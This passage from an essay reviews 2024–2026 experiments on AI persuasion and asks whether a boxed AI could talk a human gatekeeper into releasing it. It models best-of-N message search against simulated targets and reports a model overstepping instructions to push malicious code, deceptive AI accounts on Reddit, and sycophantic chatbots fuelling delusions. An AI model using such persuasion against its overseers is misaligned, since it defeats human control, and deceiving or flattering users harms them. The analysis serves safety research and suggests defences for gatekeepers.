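Defenders could also use a copy. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues gives the number of random trials needed to find every outcome that isn't very rare. If a gatekeeper had two possible answers and about 3,700 random messages all failed to get a "yes", defenders could be 95% confident that fewer than one such message in 1,000 works. The guarantee covers only the kind of message the defenders sampled, and a persuader with the same copy would not choose its messages at random.

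## What AI persuaders have achieved in experiments and outside them (2024 to 2026)

Researchers have also tested how well language models persuade people. In the usual experiment, a participant rates how much they agree with a statement, chats with a model for about ten minutes, and rates the statement again. A comparison group chats about something unrelated, and the difference between the two groups' ratings is the model's effect.

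### Conspiracy theories

Much of this work followed a 2024 paper in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory explained in their own words what they believed and why, and GPT-4 then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) notes that earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had done far worse, though the 2024 experiment didn't compare the AI with a human persuader.

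In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, which is a journal's warning of possibly serious problems. According to a Chinese news report, Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), the researchers had found the data error themselves and said the main result held after they recalculated. Other experiments have had similar results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group past about 17% of the others.

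Models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the models to argue either for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. Average belief rose substantially when the models argued for the theory and fell substantially when they argued against it.

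The omnipotence claim requires being able to move the same person in both directions. In this study, different people moved in each direction, and all of them started out undecided. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it but had little effect on what people wrote about it in mock social media posts, while arguing against it changed those posts a lot. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and models that had to stick to accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies.

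### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people took part and that their views moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation shifted views 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model.

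The most effective strategy was telling the model to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%, while larger models and personalisation added less. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, cited this as a reason for developers to be open about how they train models.

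In a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland chatted about real elections with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. PsyPost reports that about six minutes of conversation before the 2024 American election moved support by nearly four points out of 100, considerably more than a video advertisement typically does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in experiments with 19,145 people. But campaign advertisements barely change anyone's mind, so a model can outperform them and still have only a small effect.

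### Debaters, canvassers and a much faster typist

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* set a much higher standard by comparing frontier models with progressively better human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions, and the people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

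The weakest opponents were ordinary online workers. The researchers then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth. The third group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the questions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

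| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Points by which the AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. No individual debater, canvasser or worker did reliably better than the AI.

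The AI's biggest advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Slowing the AI down cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the different kinds of persuader, human and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

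Nobody knows why the number of claims matters so much. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. That would be a mistake, because one source chose all 37 claims, so they are not independent evidence.

The AI's influence was superhuman in this setting, but its advantage was modest and depended partly on the rules. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and the AI might not have beaten a friend or a family doctor. Writing even faster probably wouldn't help the AI much, because six replies of 294 words each already take about seven minutes to read, which is half the length of a typical conversation in the study.

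### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6p per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p. Linch thinks the study overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to decisions about larger donations.

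In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates. The two experiments involved 14,779 people in total. Talking to an AI for about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

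AISI included the petition result in a review of its own research, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that review, reports that result as an increase from about 21% to about 40%.

Changing people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition seem to work differently. Versions of the AI that changed more opinions didn't get more signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had, so the AI was mostly getting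 people to act on views they already held.

The AI was less successful when the action took more effort. In the first experiment, people could click up to 100 times, earning 3p per click for the organisation behind the petition. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and even that effect depended heavily on one petition.

### What an average says about one person

A rise from 21% to 40% means about 19 more people in every 100 signed and 60 still didn't. For the omnipotence claim to hold with ε at 0.01, at least 99 would have to sign after the right message, and another message would have to get at least 99 to refuse. Nobody tested whether the AI could stop people from signing.

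The AI could have persuaded more than 19 people, because the conversation may have put off some of the 21 who would have signed anyway. If it put off all 21, then it persuaded all 40 who did sign. That is very unlikely, but a comparison of averages can't rule it out.

The 60 people who didn't sign also don't disprove the claim that the right message can make anyone do anything, because each of them had one conversation and a different message might have worked.

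Each further conversation should persuade a smaller share of the people who are left, because those who refuse the first time include most of those who would refuse every time. The first conversation persuaded about 24% of the 79 people who wouldn't otherwise have signed. Ten conversations would persuade about 94% of the 79 only if that rate stayed the same in every round.

Average changes in opinion hide similar differences. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move. The share of people who changed sides is more useful. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48% of the people who started out opposed to the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. That is impressive for a quarter of an hour, but slightly more than half of the opponents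 still didn't support the policy.

Participants also had very little at stake. Signing a petition against nuclear war takes almost no effort or sacrifice, and few people have a strong reason to refuse. None of these experiments measured how quickly persuasion gets harder as the action requires more effort or sacrifice. That measurement would matter more for the omnipotence claim than another comparison with debaters.

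### How long the effects last

| What the AI changed | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs (2024) | About 20% lower | Still lower after two months |
| British political opinions (2025) | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% of the shift left after a month |
| British policy opinions (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Donations to Save the Children (2026) | 21.3p more | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

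The effect of the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments also faded. They had moved the same group of people by 7.3 points, but months later only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect lasted at least as well, despite the worry that people hadn't had time to think about its long, rapid messages.

An effect that mostly fades before election day is of little use to a politician, but it could be enough for an AI that needs someone to take a single irreversible action, such as releasing it.

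### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, people choose their own topics, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to insert its message into conversations about other things. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok did this clumsily in May 2025, when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

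Velez and colleagues tried to persuade people without their noticing. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The researchers picked this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money.

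The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect would be about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

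One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to get people talking about the economy.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on each was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views didn't change more. A passing mention may be too weak to change views. The sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

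El-Sayed and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a chatbot could persuade someone over a long period in steps too small to notice. Here the small steps didn't add up to much, and people noticed them slightly. Users of the persuasive chatbot were a little more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it.

The test doesn't rule out slow persuasion in general. The chatbot had instructions to be restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Eight weeks of chats about recipes and spreadsheets are also very different from months of confiding in a companion chatbot. But a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, and Velez and colleagues expect even less success on subjects people already feel strongly about.

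### Where is all the AI persuasion?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs that campaigns and governments were getting impressive results from AI, as they should be if it can out-persuade world champions, and found almost none. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), published after the American midterm elections of November 2026, points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

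The advertisements are fairly weak evidence, because in the experiments AI's persuasiveness came from conversation. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, so an AI effect of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those, between 10% and 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get about 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 conversations of that length. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, also reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

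Foreign influence operations haven't done much better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of that size would help a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news, and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult even with widespread AI use.

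Linch broadly agrees with the sceptics about present AI systems, rating them as more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional. But Linch also describes a field experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users. OpenAI had earlier tested similar arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, and raters put it at only about the 78th percentile.

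The accounts also lied freely, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. Linch thinks the lies make the result more realistic, since someone using AI for serious harm wouldn't follow a university's ethics rules either. This is a good point, but the people on that forum had asked strangers to argue with them, so the study doesn't show that an AI can persuade people who aren't listening.

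Some successful persuasion also wouldn't show up in polls or election results. AISI's review mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. In the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which required convincing only one person with the right access.

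A voter can ignore a text message from a campaign, but a gatekeeper whose job is to check what an AI writes has to read it. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to the gatekeeper's position than the election results, although a gatekeeper knows who is writing and has far more to lose than a participant in an experiment.

### Delusions and drastic decisions after long use

Some of the most extreme effects chatbots have had on people came from conversations in which nobody set out to persuade anyone. In 2025 *The New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet, and wrote to government agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him.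 He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

Other cases have ended in suicide, and several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had talked to chatbots at length.

OpenAI published the best-known estimates of how common such crises are in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

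These figures count people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, and many of them would have been ill anyway. Very roughly, 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so 800 million people would have about 200,000 new cases a year even without chatbots. Illness can also increase chatbot use, because someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk more, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

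Even so, chatbots probably make some of these crises worse. A friend who hears the same strange theory every night will usually object or worry, but a chatbot may keep agreeing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This happened partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training.

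Short-term approval can be a bad guide in other ways. In a talk about AISI's research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described people who sought more and more companionship from an AI while enjoying it less. She suggested that training models on people's immediate preferences may favour the features that cause this.

Brooks's case shows that weeks of ordinary text can lead someone to believe and do things that would have seemed absurd to them a month earlier. It is much weaker evidence that text can control people, because nobody chose the belief or the letters to government agencies in advance. Brooks and ChatGPT arrived at them together, each building on what the other had just said. A persuader would have to get a particular person to take a particular action, and the case doesn't show how often that would work.

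A persuader with millions of users could wait for vulnerable people to turn up, but this wouldn't help much if it needed to persuade one of two particular employees. OpenAI estimates that about seven in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if a chatbot could make every such user do whatever it wanted, the chance that at least one of the two employees was among them that week would be only about 0.14%.

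## What modelling a target's feelings and social reactions adds (2024 to 2026)

To persuade one of two particular employees, an AI would need to predict how each would react. Some writers think this is the only difficulty, and that a persuader with a good enough model of its target could get anyone to do almost anything.

### Persuasion as a search

One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that persuasion becomes an optimisation problem once the persuader can simulate the target. The persuader searches for the message with the best predicted result, sends it, observes the real reaction, corrects the simulation, and repeats. Dezfouli's steering networks were also trained on simulated players.

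The same commenter thought the model mainly needs to include what the target wants and wants to avoid, so that the persuader can choose arguments suggesting that agreeing will bring more of the first and less of the second. Another commenter replied that this is a fairly small part of persuasion. Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games, and cult leaders often try to change what their members value. The second commenter added that the same words have different effects coming from a big, frightening man, a small child or an AI.

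Suppose an AI is trying to get an employee to approve an unusual request. If it models only her beliefs, it might predict that she will approve once she thinks the request is safe. But she may still refuse because she is afraid of being blamed if something goes wrong, is proud that nobody has ever fooled her, doesn't trust the AI, or knows that her manager will ask about it tomorrow. Telling her that the rest of the team has already agreed could reassure her if she hates to stand out, but put her off if she values her independence.

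The target's colleagues matter because the target imagines their reactions before acting. Most of Milgram's volunteers stopped when two other "teachers" refused to go on. A persuader that modelled only the individual volunteer would have wrongly predicted that most would continue.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated target that breaks the persuader's message into separate claims, updates its beliefs, and then writes its next reply. All three steps are about belief, but someone who believes a box is safe to open may still keep it shut because a colleague would be furious.

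### How much a better model is worth

A simple calculation shows what the persuader gains from the model and what it gains from trying more messages. Suppose the true effects of the possible messages on one target follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. The persuader has N messages and a model that predicts the effect of each. The correlation between the predictions and the true effects is r, so r = 0 means that the model is useless and r = 1 means that it is perfect. If the persuader sends the message with the highest prediction, that message will on average beat a randomly chosen one by

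3 × r × E[max of N].

E[max of N] is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of N random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is about 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. The formula multiplies by r because some messages get high predictions only because of the model's errors, and those messages do worse than predicted.

| Accuracy of the model (r) | Gain from the best of 1,000 | Gain from the best of 1,000,000 |
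|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 9.7 points | 14.6 points |

Trying a thousand times as many messages raises the gain by only half, while going from a poor model to a perfect one multiplies it by five. A persuader with r = 0.2 would need around 10^58 messages to match the gain from a perfect model with a thousand messages. Computing power therefore helps much more if the persuader can use it to improve the model than if it only produces more text.

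Even the best message may fail. Suppose messages move a target by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the target won't act without a shift of 40. A persuader who used a perfect model of the target to choose the best of a million messages would achieve a shift of 24.6 points on average. Reaching 40 would require a message ten standard deviations above the average, and finding one would take about 10^23 attempts.

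The bell curve also has no upper end, so it assumes that a long enough list of messages will contain one that achieves any given shift. Nobody has shown this, and a real person may have a limit. The standard deviation depends on the target too. For someone who will refuse whatever the message says, it is zero, so the gain is zero for every N and every r.

### Do facts about the target help?

Most experiments on personalisation give the persuader a few facts about each person, such as age and political party. Their results are mixed, and the best-known positive result is weaker than it first looked.

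In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would come to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

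That figure combines the effect of the facts with everything else GPT-4 does better than a human debater. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the facts, and the odds were 48.7% higher with them. The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that to a calculation error. The plausible range runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. Human debaters showed no clear benefit from the same facts.

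In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues. The generic messages moved people by 6.20 points on average and the tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved people by 3.12 points. Giving the model more facts about the recipient, up to nine, didn't detectably help either.

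In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they were matched to people's psychological profiles. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

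Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested whether personalisation affects charitable donations. Participants read posts from six cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. The researchers sorted them into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some of the posts addressed the reader's own group. Personalisation helped in one of the two experiments. In the other, posts written for the wrong kind of person did worse, which suggests that a persuader with an inaccurate model of the target may do better with no model at all.

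*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes closest to testing the full loop. Its researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply during a conversation. For about half of the training conversations, the researchers also gave this model the person's starting opinion, reasons for it, and details such as age, ideology and trust in AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the gain from personalisation in that work as comparatively small.

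Such small gains have two possible explanations. A model may know too little about a person from a list of attributes, or may fall back on stereotypes, in which case better data would help. But people may also respond to messages in much the same way, so that the best argument for you is usually the best argument for your neighbour. A persuader could then find that argument by testing on strangers and would gain little from knowing you. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested both possibilities. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they also agreed with critics that their experiment doesn't show personalisation to be ineffective, and said they expected later systems to benefit more from it.

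According to the survey, a persuader who can personalise has strictly more options than one who can't, and can still send the generic message if that is best. A perfect model of the target could therefore never make a persuader worse off, but how much it would help is an open question. The experiments can't settle it, because nine attributes are very far from a perfect model.

But knowing more about a person doesn't by itself guarantee that a chatbot will persuade them. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an AI to bring a summary of their preferences from it, so that the new chatbot could adapt to them. The new chatbot's hidden arguments still had very little effect.

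### Reading feelings during a conversation

Facts collected beforehand can't show that someone has just become annoyed, but measurements taken during a conversation might. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held, and in two of these conversations the model received the measurements. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

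Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. That is a big difference, but the measurements may not have caused it, because the model also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone in the conversations with measurements, and not in the others. With those instructions, it might have done just as well using another person's heart rate. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't, so it seems to have asked less and asserted more.

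In an earlier test, judges compared replies written with and without the measurements and the instructions. They saw signs that the model had adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. The measurements clearly changed what the model wrote, but nobody tested whether it had read the emotions correctly.

Language models can seem sensitive to feelings. Caffier and colleagues cite studies in which people rated a model's relationship advice as more empathetic than advice from humans. But seeming empathetic doesn't always get people to act. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but didn't consistently change what they gave.

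### Planning around another mind

Using knowledge of someone's mind also takes planning. A persuader that doesn't know what its target cares about has to ask, work out what the answer implies, and then choose what to say. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want "theory of mind". Most tests of it in language models involve answering questions about characters in a story.

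Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which the persuader has to plan around what the target knows and values. The target chooses among three policies with different effects on things such as safety and speed of development. At first the target knows only some of the effects and prefers policy C. The persuader knows them all and wants the target to choose A. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold others. The right selection depends on what the target already knows and cares about.

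In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the target's values and knowledge, but no better than chance when it had to find them out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

The researchers then replaced the program with people, and o3 outperformed the human persuaders both when these people played an assigned role and when they acted on their own opinions. The advantage was statistically clear only when o3 could see information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for example through rhetoric. This fits the finding that AI's advantage over expert debaters came largely from the number of facts it supplied, which doesn't require knowing the listener.

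These results suggest that current AI persuasion relies less on understanding the target's mind than its success might imply. They also leave a lot of room for improvement. o3 is an old model by late 2026, and a newer one that asked the right questions could combine a real understanding of the target with the rhetorical skill that already works.

### How accurate are simulated people?

The accuracy r in the calculation depends on how well a model can predict reactions to particular messages. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, measured something close to this for news headlines. The website Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Jung and An gave models 2,892 pairs of these headlines and checked how often the models picked the one that got more clicks.

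| Predictor | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Small model (Qwen3-8B), asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| The same small model, trained on records of clicks | 86.5% |

In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" beat a headline that asked why nobody calls Batman crazy. Both untrained models picked the losing headline. The smaller one generally favoured headlines with questions, which people say they like but which got fewer clicks. Training on what readers had done mattered far more than model size.

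If the predictions and the true effects both followed bell curves, these scores would correspond to correlations of about 0.12, 0.64 and 0.91. With a thousand messages and a standard deviation of 3 points, the gains would be roughly 1, 6 and 9 points. The real correlations must be lower, because Jung and An took the pair with the clearest difference from each experiment. When the trained model picked the best headline from all those tested together, usually about four, it was right 46% of the time.

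A model can therefore predict some of a crowd's reactions quite well if it has seen enough of that crowd's behaviour. The winning superhero headline had more than four times the click rate of the losing one (1.2% against 0.27%), but almost 99% of the readers who saw it still did not click.

A "digital twin" is a simulation of one particular person, which is what the simulation argument depends on. Twins are harder to make than simulated audiences because there is less data on any one person. Upworthy had thousands of tests to learn from, while no gatekeeper has reacted to thousands of attempts to get a box opened. People are also inconsistent, so a model can be right about someone's usual reaction and wrong about their reaction on a given occasion.

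Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable, which is a particular problem for a persuader. Jung and An cite one study in which models drifted towards a hyperactive "positive average person", and another in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who hadn't bought the product. A persuader that tested its messages on such a simulation would keep getting agreement to things the real person would refuse. Jung and An also cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

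### Playing chess without a queen

People who doubt that intelligence can overcome a big disadvantage sometimes point to chess. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games that its author, an amateur rated about 1100, played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. The amateur won about 90% of the games in which Stockfish started without its queen. By analogy, an AI in a box with no hands, money or allies ought to lose to an ordinary person who can say no, even if the AI is a genius.

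Stockfish may have been the wrong program for this test because it looks for moves that are good against the best replies. Without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so the program doesn't particularly favour the move most likely to confuse an amateur.

LeelaQueenOdds is a chess program designed to play against people while missing its queen. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and others, its developers train such programs on hundreds of thousands of games in which one side starts with pieces missing and the other imitates human play. The program learns which positions people handle badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put its strength without a queen at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the speed of the game. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it drew a match with Hikaru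 Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in very fast games, usually with about a minute for each player.

A later improvement shows how much depends on the model of the opponent. Chess programs search through possible continuations, and the further an ordinary search goes, the better the replies it expects. The program eventually finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a search that estimates the opponent's likely replies early on and then freezes the estimate. The program keeps improving its own moves while the imagined opponent stays as fallible as before. Joshi tested both methods without a queen against the same opponent:

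| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation eventually made the program play worse when its model of the opponent was wrong. Improving that model took it from losing most games to winning most of them. A much more capable player can therefore overcome a handicap, at least when its opponents make mistakes that it can predict.

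LeelaQueenOdds can make up for a missing queen against most opponents without knowing who is playing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post about a related program, notes that the program learned from a model of human play in general, and suggests that it could do better by studying a particular player's past games. Nobody knows how much this would help. But LeelaQueenOdds's success with only a general model of people should worry anyone who takes comfort from the weak results on personalisation.

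Humans do much better against a chess engine when they have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a version of the engine that starts without a rook performed at a rating of 2909 in games of a few minutes, but only 2321 in games with 90 minutes a side. A player rated 588 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97%. If persuasion is similar, a gatekeeper who can sleep on a decision is much safer than one who has to answer at once.

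Other differences between chess and persuasion favour the gatekeeper. A chess player has to move, and every move is another chance to make a mistake, whereas a gatekeeper can repeat the same refusal without weakening their position. The chess program also needs only to win, in whatever way its opponent's mistakes allow. The omnipotence claim would require it to make the opponent play any legal move it chose.

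A beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess found a practical defence against a program that started without its bishops and knights. The beginner kept exchanging pieces until the program had only a few possible moves, then checked each one for danger. A gatekeeper could similarly let an AI answer only from a short list of options, because skill at searching is less useful when there are fewer options to search.

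### Targets who model the persuader

A target can learn about the persuader too. In 2026 the people who run these chess programs offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead against a version that gives up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the winner, Jeffery Xiong, had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead, 20 to 14. He said his experience against the queenless program had helped.

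Wei and colleagues cite a theory that people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic, and research showing that a warning can prompt them to argue back. In their own experiment, participants at first rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had data on their heart rate and pupil size. After the researchers told them about the sensors, the advantage fell to 0.33 points. But this was also later in the experiment, so participants may have been getting tired of the chatbot. There was no clear sign that its effect on their opinions had shrunk, so people may become more critical of a persuader without becoming much harder to persuade.

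A target who understands the best-of-N calculation has another reason for caution. Suppose an average argument would move her by 5 points, and a persuader with a perfect model of her finds one that moves her by 14.7. If the persuader would have searched just as hard for an argument on the other side, the extra 9.7 points come from the search and aren't evidence about who is right. The persuader can account for her caution, so she does better with a rule that doesn't depend on outthinking the persuader, such as never approving a request on the day it is made.

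A persuader also takes a risk by assuming that the target will stay naive. One developer in Kaufman's thread said that programs that relied on the opponent being weak sometimes blundered, so the developers now reserve part of the search for ordinary, careful play. Similarly, a target who sees through a manipulative message may stop trusting anything else the persuader says, and a model that leaves out that reaction would still recommend the message.

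### What a perfect model couldn't do

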